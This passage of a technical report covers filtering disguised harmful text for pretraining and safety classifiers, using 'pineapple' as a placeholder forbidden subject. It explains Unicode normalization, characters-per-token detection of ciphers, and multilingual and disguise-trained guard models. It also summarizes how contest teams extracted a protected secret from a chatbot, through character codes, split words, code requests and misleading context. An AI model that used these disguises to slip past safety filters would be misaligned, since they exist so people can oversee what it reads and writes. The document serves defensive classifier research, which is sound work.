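A program that normalizes disguised text can take these steps in order:

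1. Delete invisible characters, such as soft hyphens and zero-width spaces.
2. Replace homoglyphs with the letters they imitate, using a confusables table, which is a list of look-alike pairs.
3. Apply NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure that replaces stylized characters with ordinary ones.
4. Rejoin runs of single letters with spaces between them.
5. Reverse leetspeak wherever the result is a dictionary word.
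6. Decode known encodings such as Base64, try the 25 alphabet shifts, and keep a result only if it is readable.

The program then repeats the steps until a full pass changes nothing, because undoing one disguise can reveal another. A limit on the number of passes stops anyone from wasting the program's computing time with deeply nested encodings.

The table shows one string at each step. The string's first word has a full-width "Ｐ" (a wide letter designed to line up with Chinese and Japanese characters), a soft hyphen (shown here as a dot), and a Cyrillic "а". The second word is leetspeak with spaces between the characters, and the last part is Base64.

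| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Start | Ｐl·аnt p 1 n 3 a p p l 3 aW4gYSBwMHQ= |
| 1. Invisible characters | Ｐlаnt p 1 n 3 a p p l 3 aW4gYSBwMHQ= |
| 2. Homoglyphs | Ｐlant p 1 n 3 a p p l 3 aW4gYSBwMHQ= |
| 3. NFKC | Plant p 1 n 3 a p p l 3 aW4gYSBwMHQ= |
| 4. Spaced letters | Plant p1n3appl3 aW4gYSBwMHQ= |
| 5. Leetspeak | Plant pineapple aW4gYSBwMHQ= |
| 6. Encodings | Plant pineapple in a p0t |
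| Second pass, step 5 | Plant pineapple in a pot |
| Third pass | No change, so the program stops |

The checks in steps 5 and 6 prevent the program from damaging the text. Without the dictionary check, step 5 would turn the "4" in the Base64 string into an "a", and the string would no longer decode correctly. Step 6 needs a readability check because any four-letter word, such as "ripe", is also valid Base64 and decodes to meaningless bytes.

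### NFC and NFKC

Unicode often has more than one way to store what a reader would consider the same character. The "é" in "café" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines procedures that remove such differences. One of them, NFC, splits each character into its parts, puts any accents in a fixed order and recombines them, so both versions of "é" end up identical. NFC merges only characters that should always look and behave the same.

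NFKC does this too, but it also replaces characters that differ in style from an ordinary equivalent.

| Text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" plus a separate accent | é | é |
| Full-width Ｐ | Ｐ | P |
| ﬁ as a single character | ﬁ | fi |
| 2⁵ | 2⁵ | 25 |
| Soft hyphen | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Cyrillic а | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| p1n3appl3 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The fourth row shows why the Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC must not be "blindly applied". NFKC turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25.

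NFKC doesn't convert the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a" it resembles, because Unicode classifies it as a letter of another alphabet, not a stylized Latin "a", and lists no Latin equivalent for it. NFKC also leaves all ASCII text (unaccented English letters, digits and basic punctuation) unchanged, so it can't undo leetspeak or spaced-out letters.

A separate standard, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), lists pairs of look-alike characters. The standard covers ways to detect security problems, such as a username that imitates someone else's. The list has about 6,565 characters and is meant for detecting look-alikes, not for rewriting text, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

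The order of the steps matters because the list and NFKC conflict in 31 cases. The long "ſ" of old printing looks like an "f" but is a form of "s", so the list converts it to "f" and NFKC converts it to "s". A program that applied the full list first would turn "ſun" into "fun". The order matters less with a short table of Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes. Some characters need both steps. NFKC turns a bold mathematical alpha into an ordinary Greek one, which the table can then replace with a Latin "a".

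### Where reversal is ambiguous or harmful

In leetspeak, "1" can stand for "i", "l" or the number itself. "P1n3appl3" has 12 possible readings (three for the "1" times two for each "3"), but only "pineapple" is a word. "Fa11" could be "fall" or "fail". A program that reads "5" as "s" and "0" as "o" would turn the number 50 into "so", so it should skip strings that contain only digits.

Rejoining spaced-out letters can also be ambiguous. "T o g e t h e r" could be "together" or "to get her". A program that joins every run of single letters will also merge initials or a table's column labels.

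Normalization mostly damages text in languages other than English. A table that replaced every Cyrillic look-alike with a Latin letter would turn the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, into the English "cop". A normalizer can avoid this by changing only words that mix alphabets, but it then misses English words spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. Some normalizers also strip accents. In Spanish, that changes "año" (year) to "ano" (anus), which a blocklist might well contain.

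Some writing systems need invisible characters. Thai and Khmer don't put spaces between words, so a zero-width space can mark where a word ends, as Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Institutional Books*, their account of processing a million digitized books from Harvard. Persian uses a similar character inside words. Some emoji also depend on invisible characters. Di Cristofaro (2025) notes in *Data interference* that the face with spiral eyes is two emoji with an invisible joiner between them, so deleting the joiner leaves two separate pictures.

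Because of this damage, developers should normalize a copy for the classifier and keep the original. The documentation for MetaCPAN's *Unicode::Security* library similarly describes text converted with the confusables list as an intermediate form that should not be displayed or stored. Lowry-Duda and colleagues apply only light changes, including NFC, to the text they publish, and use NFKC on temporary copies for tasks such as finding duplicate passages.

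A classifier can also score both the original and decoded versions of a text and flag it if either score is too high. This protects against decoding errors that hide harmful content, but it doubles the classifier's work and can add false positives.

None of these steps helps with code words. "Plant a hedgehog in a pot" comes out exactly as it went in.

### What normalization did for detectors of AI-written text

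The clearest measurements come from research on software that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a text. People who want to fool this software use some of the same disguises, including homoglyphs and invisible characters.

Most tests alter only the machine-written text. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, also altered human writing. They took 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written documents from RAID, a public benchmark, and ran nine detectors on the original and altered versions. They set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag about 1% of unaltered human documents.

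One of the detectors measures how probable each token is under a language model, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable. After the researchers inserted zero-width characters, this detector flagged 98.5% of the human-written documents as machine-written. The text probably looked predictable because the same inserted character kept recurring.

To clean the text, Shill and Nandi deleted the zero-width characters, replaced homoglyphs using a table of 47 pairs, and applied NFKC. The detector's false positives fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. The cleaning exactly restored 97% of the documents that had contained zero-width characters, and the rest differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the original.

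The cleaning exactly restored only 31% of documents altered with homoglyphs, mainly because the table lacked one of the two look-alikes that the benchmark uses for capital "I". The restored text was otherwise nearly identical to the original, and the detectors caught 86% to 104% as much machine-written text as they had before the alteration.

The researchers also tested whether a larger table would close such gaps, using the 1,861 pairs on Unicode's list that map to ASCII characters. They compared the two tables on RAID and on DetectRL, a second benchmark with its own homoglyph substitutions.

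| | 47 pairs | 1,861 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs reversed in RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Homoglyphs reversed in DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Unaltered RAID documents changed | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Detectors that wrongly flagged more unaltered human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The larger table maps many characters to the same letter, so it introduces mistakes. For example, it can turn a look-alike of capital "I" into a lowercase "l". The smaller table did well on RAID partly because it covers nearly all the characters used there. It missed over a third of the substitutions in DetectRL, which better indicates how a short table would do against someone who chose characters without regard to the table.

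Cleaning the text didn't help against synonyms. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms reduced the share of machine-written documents caught by Binoculars, one of the better detectors, from 74% to 30%. The cleaning program can't reverse synonyms or code words because it has no record of the original words.

### What carries over to harm classifiers

The restoration rates should carry over to other classifiers, at least for English text altered in the same way. If cleaning restores a document exactly, any classifier will give it the same result as the original.

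The fall in false accusations probably won't carry over to pretraining filters and safety classifiers. It depended on how one kind of detector reacts to invisible characters, and even similar detectors reacted very differently. One version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of human documents with zero-width characters, while a version that used a different language model and did better on unaltered text flagged 99.9%. A blocklist would instead miss the altered words. The two guard models that Zhang and colleagues tested already blocked most harmful prompts with invisible characters, so cleaning would help them less.

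These experiments also didn't include full pages of leetspeak, spaced-out letters, Base64 or ciphers, so they provide no evidence about the last three normalization steps.

In a 2024 competition at SaTML, a machine learning security conference, teams tried to get a chatbot to reveal a secret protected by written instructions, filters in ordinary code, and filters that used a language model. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, sorted the successful methods into four classes: character codes, split words, requests involving program code, and misleading context. The thesis names two kinds of countermeasure, normalizing the input and isolating the system's instructions from the surrounding context.

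Normalization works best on character codes and split words, because a program can recover the original letters. Requests involving program code are harder to normalize, because a word may appear only when the code runs. A misleading context may contain only plain words, which leaves normalization nothing to undo. Maloyan also reports that a defense with several layers cut the attack success rate from 90% to between 15% and 25%, but that result doesn't show how much normalization contributed.

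A filter on the chatbot's output also needs to undo or detect disguises. If a user gets the model to spell out a secret with spaces between the letters, a program that searches the reply for the secret will miss it.

### Normalizing at use and normalizing the training data

Normalizing text just before classification helps, but normalizing the classifier's training examples can do harm. Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, trained versions of another detector of AI-written text on raw or normalized text, then tested each version on both. The table shows the share of machine-written text that each combination caught on RAID at a false positive rate of 1%.

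| Training text | Text at use | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6% |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% |
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5% |

RAID contains each document in its original form and in 11 altered forms. Normalization reverses three of the alterations (homoglyphs, zero-width spaces and extra spaces between words), which makes those copies identical to the original. Deduplication then deletes them. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, 1,223 were still distinct after normalization, a loss of 35.4%. The remaining text contains no examples of those disguises for a detector to train on.

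The gap in the last row comes almost entirely from homoglyphs and zero-width spaces. The detector trained on normalized text caught only 11% of machine-written documents with homoglyphs and 1% of those with zero-width spaces when the documents weren't normalized first. The detector trained on raw text caught 86% and 74%. When the team also normalized the text at use, detection rose to 97% for both disguises, the same as for unaltered documents.

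The smaller differences in the table are less certain. The team trained each version only once, and in a separate check, three training runs of one version differed by as much as 10.7 percentage points. The versions trained on normalized text also had fewer examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of losing disguised examples from the effect of having fewer examples overall. But the weakness on exactly the disguises missing from the training data is hard to explain except by their absence.

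Normalizing text at inference time barely changed the results on three other English test sets, none of which contained this kind of disguise. Mady and colleagues tested only English, and their normalizer strips accents and every invisible formatting character, so the same can't be assumed for other languages.

For a pretraining filter, "at use" means when the filter screens the corpus. The developers would normalize a copy of each page for the filter, then discard the copy. If they normalized the corpus, any harmful disguised page that the filter missed would go into training in plain words, and the model would probably learn more from it than from the disguised version.

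### Counting characters per token

A filter can also look for signs of disguise without trying to undo it. Because tokenizers split unfamiliar strings into fragments, encoded text needs more tokens for the same number of characters. The average number of characters per token is simply

characters per token = length of the text in characters / number of tokens.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives an example using a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the plain passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3, the passage is the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

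The same arithmetic works for a single sentence. "Cut the top off a ripe pineapple" has 32 characters, including spaces. If the tokenizer uses two tokens for "pineapple" and one for each other word, the sentence has eight tokens and averages 4.0 characters per token. The ROT13 version, "Phg gur gbc bss n evcr cvarnccyr", also has 32 characters. The study's threshold for GPT-4o's tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter flags this version if it takes 11 or more tokens, which is likely for seven words that aren't English.

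To set the thresholds, Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts and encoded each in five ways: a Caesar cipher, Base64, binary code, reversed text, and leetspeak that replaced every "a", "b", "e", "g", "i", "l", "o", "s" and "t". For each of four tokenizers, they looked for the threshold that best separated the plain prompts from the encoded ones.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy | Implied false positive rate |
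|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The paper doesn't report false positive rates, but its separate comparisons of the plain prompts with each encoding make it possible to estimate them. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, accuracy was 99.6% for Caesar, Base64, binary and leetspeak alike. Such different encodings would hardly produce identical results unless nearly all the errors were plain prompts misclassified as encoded, since the plain prompts were the same each time. An error rate of 0.4% on about 39,600 texts is roughly 160 errors, or 0.8% of the plain prompts. Reversed text was slightly harder to detect, probably because some short strings are common in both directions.

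The overall accuracy figures make the method look better than it would perform in practice, since five-sixths of the texts were encoded. The researchers also seem to have measured accuracy on the same prompts they used to choose the thresholds. That probably made little difference, because they had only one threshold to choose per tokenizer.

### Perplexity

An older method looks for high perplexity, since encoded text should be hard to predict. Some quality filters also calculate perplexity. Using three small models with 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters, Zychlinski and Kainan found that perplexity alone didn't clearly separate plain prompts from encoded ones. Perplexity and characters per token together did separate them clearly.

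One likely reason is that some encodings are repetitive. Binary code consists only of zeros, ones and spaces, so even a small model has few possible characters to predict at each step. A larger model might also predict Base64 or ROT13 fairly well if it had learned those encodings. Perplexity would then become a worse detector as the model used to calculate it improved, whereas characters per token depends only on the tokenizer's vocabulary.

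Perplexity also flags unusual but harmless text. Lowry-Duda and colleagues used a closely related measure, bits per byte, to score 1.4 billion paragraphs from the Harvard books. Most of the highest-scoring paragraphs had been garbled in scanning, but the researchers warn that mathematical notation and less common languages also score high. They therefore published the range of scores within each book, so that users can find paragraphs unusual for that book instead of applying one cutoff to all books.

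### Program code, short passages and rare languages

Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test program code. Code has many brackets and short variable names, so its average number of characters per token is probably closer to the threshold than that of ordinary prose. Tokenizers often split numbers into pieces of one to three digits, so a table of figures could easily fall below the threshold. Web pages also contain harmless encoded strings, such as small images stored as Base64. A filter for a general corpus would need separate thresholds for code and tables, or would have to check pages with a low average further before deleting them.

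The method worked on prompts as short as about three tokens, so it could check a page one paragraph at a time for disguised passages. Suppose one of the six paragraphs in the 600-word page on growing pineapples is in ROT13. If the plain paragraphs average 4.8 characters per token and the encoded one averages 2.1, the whole page averages about 3.9, which is well above the threshold, and the encoded paragraph goes undetected. Calculating the average for each paragraph separately easily reveals it.

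The researchers suggest a sliding window that checks a few tokens at a time, five in their example. This could find a single leetspeak word, but it gives the filter many more chances to be wrong. A 1,000-token page contains 200 non-overlapping windows of five tokens. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1% of plain windows, and the errors were independent, it would flag 18% of plain pages (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Names, abbreviations and numbers would cause many of these errors. Requiring several flagged windows in a row would reduce them, but the filter would then miss isolated leetspeak words.

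Other languages are harder to handle. Ordinary Chinese text has few characters per token because each character carries more meaning, and the study found that the measure also had trouble telling Arabic from encoded English. To address this, Zychlinski and Kainan add the tokenizer from GPT-2, which was built mainly for English. It splits a Chinese character into pieces that mean nothing by themselves, and each piece decodes to at least one placeholder character. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, so it decodes to at least six characters, twice its original length. English and Base64 text stay the same length.

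This lets a filter set Chinese and Arabic pages aside, but it doesn't show whether any of them are encoded. It also doesn't help with languages such as Swahili that use the same letters as English. A tokenizer trained on little Swahili will split its words into short pieces, and the GPT-2 test will treat the page like English. Ordinary Swahili could then fall below a threshold set on English prompts. A developer could set a threshold for each language, but sorting the pages would require language identifiers, which are unreliable on rare languages and disguised text.

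### Running these steps over a web corpus

Simple normalization takes little compute, even for a very large corpus. Lowry-Duda and colleagues used 46 hours of processing on a single core to apply NFC to 242 billion tokens of text and remove zero-width spaces. At the same rate, 10 trillion tokens would take about 1,900 core-hours, which a cluster with 1,000 cores could finish in about two hours. Looking up words to reverse leetspeak and trying each alphabet shift would take longer, but these steps don't need a language model either.

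Scoring every paragraph with a language model takes far more compute. It took the same team about 2,000 GPU-hours, even though their model had only 600 million parameters. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take more than 80,000 GPU-hours, and the 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would take about two million. Counting characters per token adds almost no compute, because developers have to tokenize their training text anyway.

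The rarity of encoded pages is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Suppose one page in 10,000 is encoded, and a filter catches all of them with a false positive rate of 0.8%. In a corpus of a billion pages, it would flag 100,000 encoded pages and about eight million plain ones, so only about 1.2% of the flagged pages would be encoded. The real share would probably be lower, since the web has much more code, tabular data and text in other languages than the prompts used to set the threshold. Many of the encoded pages would also be harmless, such as spoilers in ROT13.

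Developers could therefore use a low average to select pages for the more compute-intensive normalization steps, but they shouldn't delete every such page. The program would try to decode the roughly eight million flagged pages and pass any readable result to the harm classifier. If nothing decodes, the page is probably a table or text in another language, though it could be in a cipher the program can't decode.

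The normalized copy should go only to the harm classifier. If developers also ran the language and quality rules on it, pages written entirely in ROT13 would read as ordinary English and pass rules that now remove most of them. Any harmful page the classifier missed would then stay in the corpus, still in ROT13.

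## Training classifiers on more languages, coded words and disguised examples

Normalization can restore a word's spelling, but it doesn't help a classifier process Swahili or recognize "hedgehog" as a code word for "pineapple". Developers can also train or instruct the classifier to handle more kinds of text directly, and researchers have tried this with other languages, code words and disguised spelling.

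### Guards trained in many languages

Most labeled datasets of harmful text are in English, so developers often build multilingual guard models by translating one of them. For *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) used translation models to turn the English dataset behind the guard model WildGuard into 1.47 million examples in languages such as Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Polish. They copied each English label to its translations, then added 430,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, labeled by GPT-4o. The combined dataset covers 17 languages.

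Copying labels to translated examples works only if the translation keeps the meaning. Human checkers read 50 examples in each language, and their majority labels for the originals and the translations agreed closely (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual checkers agreed with each other much less about what was harmful (0.46), so the labels are a bigger source of doubt than the translations.

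Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's guard, supports 119 languages and dialects. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes 1.19 million training examples, of which 27% are in Chinese and 22% in English. Every other language makes up less than 10%. The team translated material into 15 further languages and relied on the underlying Qwen3 model for the rest.

The team also generated pairs of examples with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless. If pineapples were forbidden, "How do I grow a pineapple?" might be paired with "How do I grow a tomato?", so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag the word "grow". A third label, "controversial", covers text that only some policies would allow.

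The table shows the F1 scores that the Qwen Team measured on prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic language. "Controversial" counts as unsafe here.

| Language | WildGuard (7B) | PolyGuard (7B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9% | 91.2% | 92.1% |
| Russian | 63.9% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Japanese | 53.1% | 90.2% | 91.3% |
| French | 74.8% | 89.4% | 90.8% |
| Chinese | 80.6% | 89.1% | 90.6% |
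| Spanish | 80.3% | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Korean | 52.9% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| Arabic | 17.3% | 84.9% | 88.4% |
| Indonesian | 41.5% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| 30 other languages (average) | 37.5% | 78.6% | 83.9% |

WildGuard, trained on English, did best in English and failed almost completely in Arabic. The two multilingual guards lost only a few points in most of the major languages. Both did worst in Indonesian among the languages listed, even though Qwen3Guard's training data included more Indonesian than Russian.

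Qwen3Guard's results in less common languages depend heavily on its middle label, "controversial". If that label counts as safe, the model's F1 score falls by 17 points in English and by 40 points in the 30 other languages. The model apparently detects problems in those languages but rates their severity with less confidence.

High F1 scores can also hide false positives when most of the test examples are harmful. In one set of English replies from RTP-LX, only 26 of 999 were harmless, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 score of almost 99%. The prompts may be better balanced, but we can't tell from the table alone how often these guards flag harmless text.

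### Whether more languages help with odd spelling

A safety classifier that works well on Polish may still fail on misspelled Polish. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) presents a test set of 900 Polish texts, mostly chatbot replies, with 200 harmless texts and 50 for each of 14 kinds of harm. A second copy of the set has 1 to 20 random alterations per text, including typos, missing or swapped letters, scanning errors and missing Polish accents.

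The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe labels. The team trained several versions of HerBERT, a small BERT-type model for Polish.

| Classifier | Original text | Text with errors | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on 6,487 Polish examples | 92.7% | 91.3% | 1.4 |
| HerBERT, with about 144,000 translated examples added | 93.5% | 87.9% | 5.6 |
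| PolyGuard (7B) | 92.4% | 88.2% | 4.2 |
| PolyGuard (0.5B) | 74.5% | 66.5% | 8.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 84.0% | 75.3% | 8.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on all the Polish data | 93.8% | 81.4% | 12.4 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 76.6% | 67.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted without examples | 81.2% | 55.9% | 25.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard lost about half as much as WildGuard, which suggests that its multilingual training helped. But the smallest PolyGuard, trained on the same data, lost almost as much as WildGuard. HerBERT, a Polish-only model, lost the least, so a classifier's proficiency in the language of the text seems to matter more than the number of languages it covers.

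HerBERT scored high partly because it was trained on examples from the same source as the test. The shared source doesn't explain as easily why its score barely fell when the team added errors.

Adding more training data didn't make the classifiers less sensitive to errors. All three models the team fine-tuned had their largest drop when trained on the most data. The added examples were mostly machine translations in clean spelling, so the classifiers may have learned to rely more on exact words. With only 900 test texts, differences of a point or two could be due to chance, but HerBERT's drop grew by more than that, from 1.4 to 5.6 points.

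These errors are also milder than deliberate disguise. They were random and changed about 8% of the characters on average, so they often left the most revealing words intact. Someone trying to hide the word "pineapple" would alter that word first.

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, tested stronger disguises in Russian. They ran 15 guards on harmful and harmless requests, both in plain Russian and with altered spelling or wording. Qwen3Guard's largest version missed 8% of the plain harmful requests and 15% of the disguised ones. The smallest PolyGuard missed 22% of the plain ones and 41% of the disguised ones. Both guards can read Russian, but the disguises nearly doubled the share they missed.

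Multilingual training helps more directly when the text is disguised by switching languages. Kumar and colleagues tested guards on prompts that each mix several languages. The 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard's F1 score fell from 94% on the English versions to 89% on the mixed ones, while MD-Judge's fell from 91% to 50%.

### Putting the mechanisms of coded language in a prompt

A classifier that handles a language well can still miss code words in it. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model finds more coded language if its prompt explains how such codes work.

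One taxonomy of disguised text has 11 classes of mechanism, divided into 33 subtypes. One class covers altered spelling, another reversible encodings such as ROT13, and a third ordinary words given a new meaning by convention. It describes how a reader gets from the disguised form to the intended meaning, and does not cover the text's subject or the writer's motive.

For the test, two people annotated 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts, all in English and written between October 2025 and May 2026. They marked every coded expression from context before assigning mechanisms, so that the taxonomy wouldn't influence what they counted as coded. They found coded language in 44.8% of the posts. That rate is much higher than on either platform as a whole, because the researchers searched for posts with likely code words.

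Three language models were then tested on detecting coded language with six versions of a prompt. One version contained the new taxonomy and one had no taxonomy. The other four used earlier taxonomies: a 2014 taxonomy of coded names in Chinese, Calhoun and Fawcett's account of self-censorship on TikTok, Fillies and Paschke's seven classes of algospeak, and Leal-Arenas and Corizzo's list of nine strategies. Every version included the same four solved examples. The table shows macro-F1 for deciding whether a post contained coded language.

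| Taxonomy in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 81.6% | 79.0% |
| Coded Chinese names | 75.2% | 77.6% | 76.4% |
| Calhoun and Fawcett | 75.3% | 79.8% | 78.2% |
| Fillies and Paschke | 78.2% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Leal-Arenas and Corizzo | 79.6% | 81.7% | 79.6% |
| New taxonomy | 83.9% | 83.0% | 82.2% |

All three models did best with the new taxonomy, but Claude gained only 1.4 points over using no taxonomy. Two of the older taxonomies made all three models worse. A partial list of mechanisms may lead a model to treat anything missing from the list as ordinary language.

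With a taxonomy, GPT-5.4 improved most on reversible encodings, where its recall for posts containing them rose from 59% to 95%. Recall for ordinary words with new meanings rose from 56% to 71%, the lowest of the 11 classes, since knowing that any word might be a code word doesn't reveal which ones are.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with the mechanisms. The researchers removed one class at a time from the prompt, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell each time. Removing the class for switches of language or script lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, or about 48 posts, even though only ten posts in the dataset used that mechanism. Changes in the prompt's length or ordinary variation between runs could account for the rest. A longer list may also make the model more likely to flag posts in general.

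The models flagged more when they had the new taxonomy. With it, GPT-5.4's recall in marking the coded expressions themselves rose from 48% to 62%, but its precision fell from 79% to 71%. Firoozfar and colleagues recommend using the method for initial screening and leaving decisions about harm to other models or to people.

### Why mechanisms may outlast a word list

A blocklist entry for "hedgehog" becomes useless once the group switches to "walrus". A description of how coded words work still applies, because it covers any ordinary word that people agree to use for something else. A model given that description could therefore flag "plant a walrus in well-drained soil" as suspicious the first time it appears.

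Many new codes also combine old mechanisms. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in the dataset, 257 used more than one mechanism. For example, "161" takes the initials of Anti-Fascist Action (AFA) and replaces each letter with its position in the alphabet. A list would need a separate entry for this code, but a taxonomy that includes initials and number codes already covers it.

The best evidence that the approach carries over to unfamiliar codes is a test on 800 of the Chinese restaurant reviews that Wan and colleagues collected. Firoozfar and colleagues didn't adapt their taxonomy to Chinese, but it still gave the best results with all three models. Claude's macro-F1 rose from 70.8% without a taxonomy to 80.7% with theirs, and GPT-5.4's from 49.6% to 67.2%.

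These results show transfer to another language, but they don't show whether the method will keep working over time. The researchers found many of the English posts by searching for known codes, and they had no later set of posts to test on. A new mechanism would also require a new entry in the taxonomy, as a new word does in a blocklist, though new mechanisms presumably appear much less often than new words.

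### Training on disguised examples

For altered spelling and simple encodings, developers can produce training examples automatically. Using pineapples as the forbidden subject, the steps are:

1. Take a labeled text, such as "How do I grow a pineapple?", labeled unsafe.
2. Apply a transformation. In leetspeak, the text becomes "H0w d0 1 gr0w 4 p1n34ppl3?"
3. Keep the original label, since the meaning hasn't changed.
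4. Apply the same transformation to harmless text. "How do I grow a tomato?" becomes "H0w d0 1 gr0w 4 t0m4t0?" and keeps the label safe.
5. Mix the disguised examples with plain ones and train the classifier on all of them.

The fourth step keeps the classifier from treating the disguise itself as evidence of harm. If every leetspeak example in the training data is unsafe, the easiest rule to learn is that digits inside words mean "unsafe", and the classifier will then flag the tomato question too. The strength of this false clue is

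r = P(disguised | harmful) / P(disguised | harmless).

When r is 1, disguise is equally common among harmful and harmless examples, so the classifier has to use the words to tell them apart. When r is 10, seeing a disguise multiplies the odds that a training example is harmful by 10.

Oblakov and colleagues used this method for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a Russian and English guard with 0.6 billion parameters. About 8% of its 464,092 training examples are disguised, in eight ways that include leetspeak, random capitals, invisible characters and Russian written in Latin letters. The training data also contains artificial attack prompts and harmless rewrites of them. Counting all these altered examples, r is about 1.1 for users' requests and 2.4 for chatbot replies, so an altered reply in the training data is still more likely to be harmful than a plain one.

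One of the eight disguises is text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. Someone who types the Russian word for pineapple, "ананас", with the keyboard set to English gets "fyfyfc". People often do this by accident, so harmless examples are easy to find in real use.

The team found that a larger model did not make up for a lack of such training. A 32-billion-parameter model they had considered using to label data flagged 83% of the harmless texts typed in the wrong keyboard layout, while HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 25%.

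### Disguises missing from the training data

The main objection to this method is that a classifier may learn only the transformations in its training data. Oblakov and colleagues tested HiveTraceGuard-Pro on five transformations that were in its training data and three that were not. Each test used versions of the same requests, about 345 harmful and 450 harmless.

| Alteration | In the training data | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
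|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Inserted symbols | Yes | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| Replaced symbols | Yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| All lowercase | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |

The guard did fairly well on the two changes of case it had not been trained on, but these are a weak test because lowercase text is common and the training data included random capitals. Informal rewriting changes the wording as well as the form, and the guard missed 31% of harmful requests written that way, more than with any disguise it had been trained on.

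A more direct test is to leave a transformation out of training. When the team removed wrong-layout examples from an earlier version's training data, the share of wrong-layout requests that version missed rose from 36% to 63%. It evidently hadn't learned to recognize this disguise from the others in its training data.

Small differences between two versions of a disguise can matter. In another early version of the classifier, the keyboard tables used for the training and test examples differed on six letters. That classifier missed 67.5% of the harmful wrong-layout requests. After the team matched the tables and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. Other things changed between the two classifiers, so matching the tables may not account for the whole improvement.

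The objection therefore largely holds for letter substitutions, but less so for variations on a disguise that the classifier was trained on. Consistent with this, a detector of AI-written text that was trained on normalized text missed nearly everything that contained zero-width spaces.

Some researchers have tried a more general approach, training the classifier to give the same score to different wordings of one text. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) generated paraphrases of chatbot replies, calculated one target score for each set, and fine-tuned safety classifiers to score every paraphrase close to that target. The method needs no new human labels. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, the average share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changed the classifier's verdict fell from 45% to 25%.

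They also tested styles missing from the training data, including legal language and pirate talk. On these styles, the training made the guards more consistent on unsafe replies but more likely to flag harmless ones. After training, Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict on 37% of the replies it had confidently rated unsafe, down from 58%, and on 10% of those it had confidently rated safe, up from 6%. For IBM's Granite Guardian, the share fell from 20% to 17% for unsafe replies and rose from 19% to 27% for safe ones. None of these styles disguised the spelling of words, so the experiment provides little evidence about ciphers or leetspeak.

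### How much disguised training gained

HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which was trained on disguised text, missed 13% of the harmful requests in disguised Russian and flagged 13% of the harmless ones. The Qwen3Guard model with the same number of parameters missed 21% and flagged 12%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 15% but flagged only 5%, and had a better overall score than HiveTraceGuard-Pro. For a developer who can afford it, a larger multilingual guard may be a better choice than a small one trained on disguises.

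The comparison may also favor HiveTraceGuard-Pro, because Oblakov and colleagues wrote the Russian test themselves and used it to guide development.

None of six further rounds of training reduced both kinds of error at once. Whenever the guard caught more disguised harmful requests, it also flagged more disguised harmless ones, and vice versa. One round cut false positives on wrong-layout text from 26% to 22% but raised the share of disguised harmful requests that the guard missed from 9.7% to 11.6%. Every version had 0.6 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether a larger model would avoid this trade-off.

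### Classifiers that read characters

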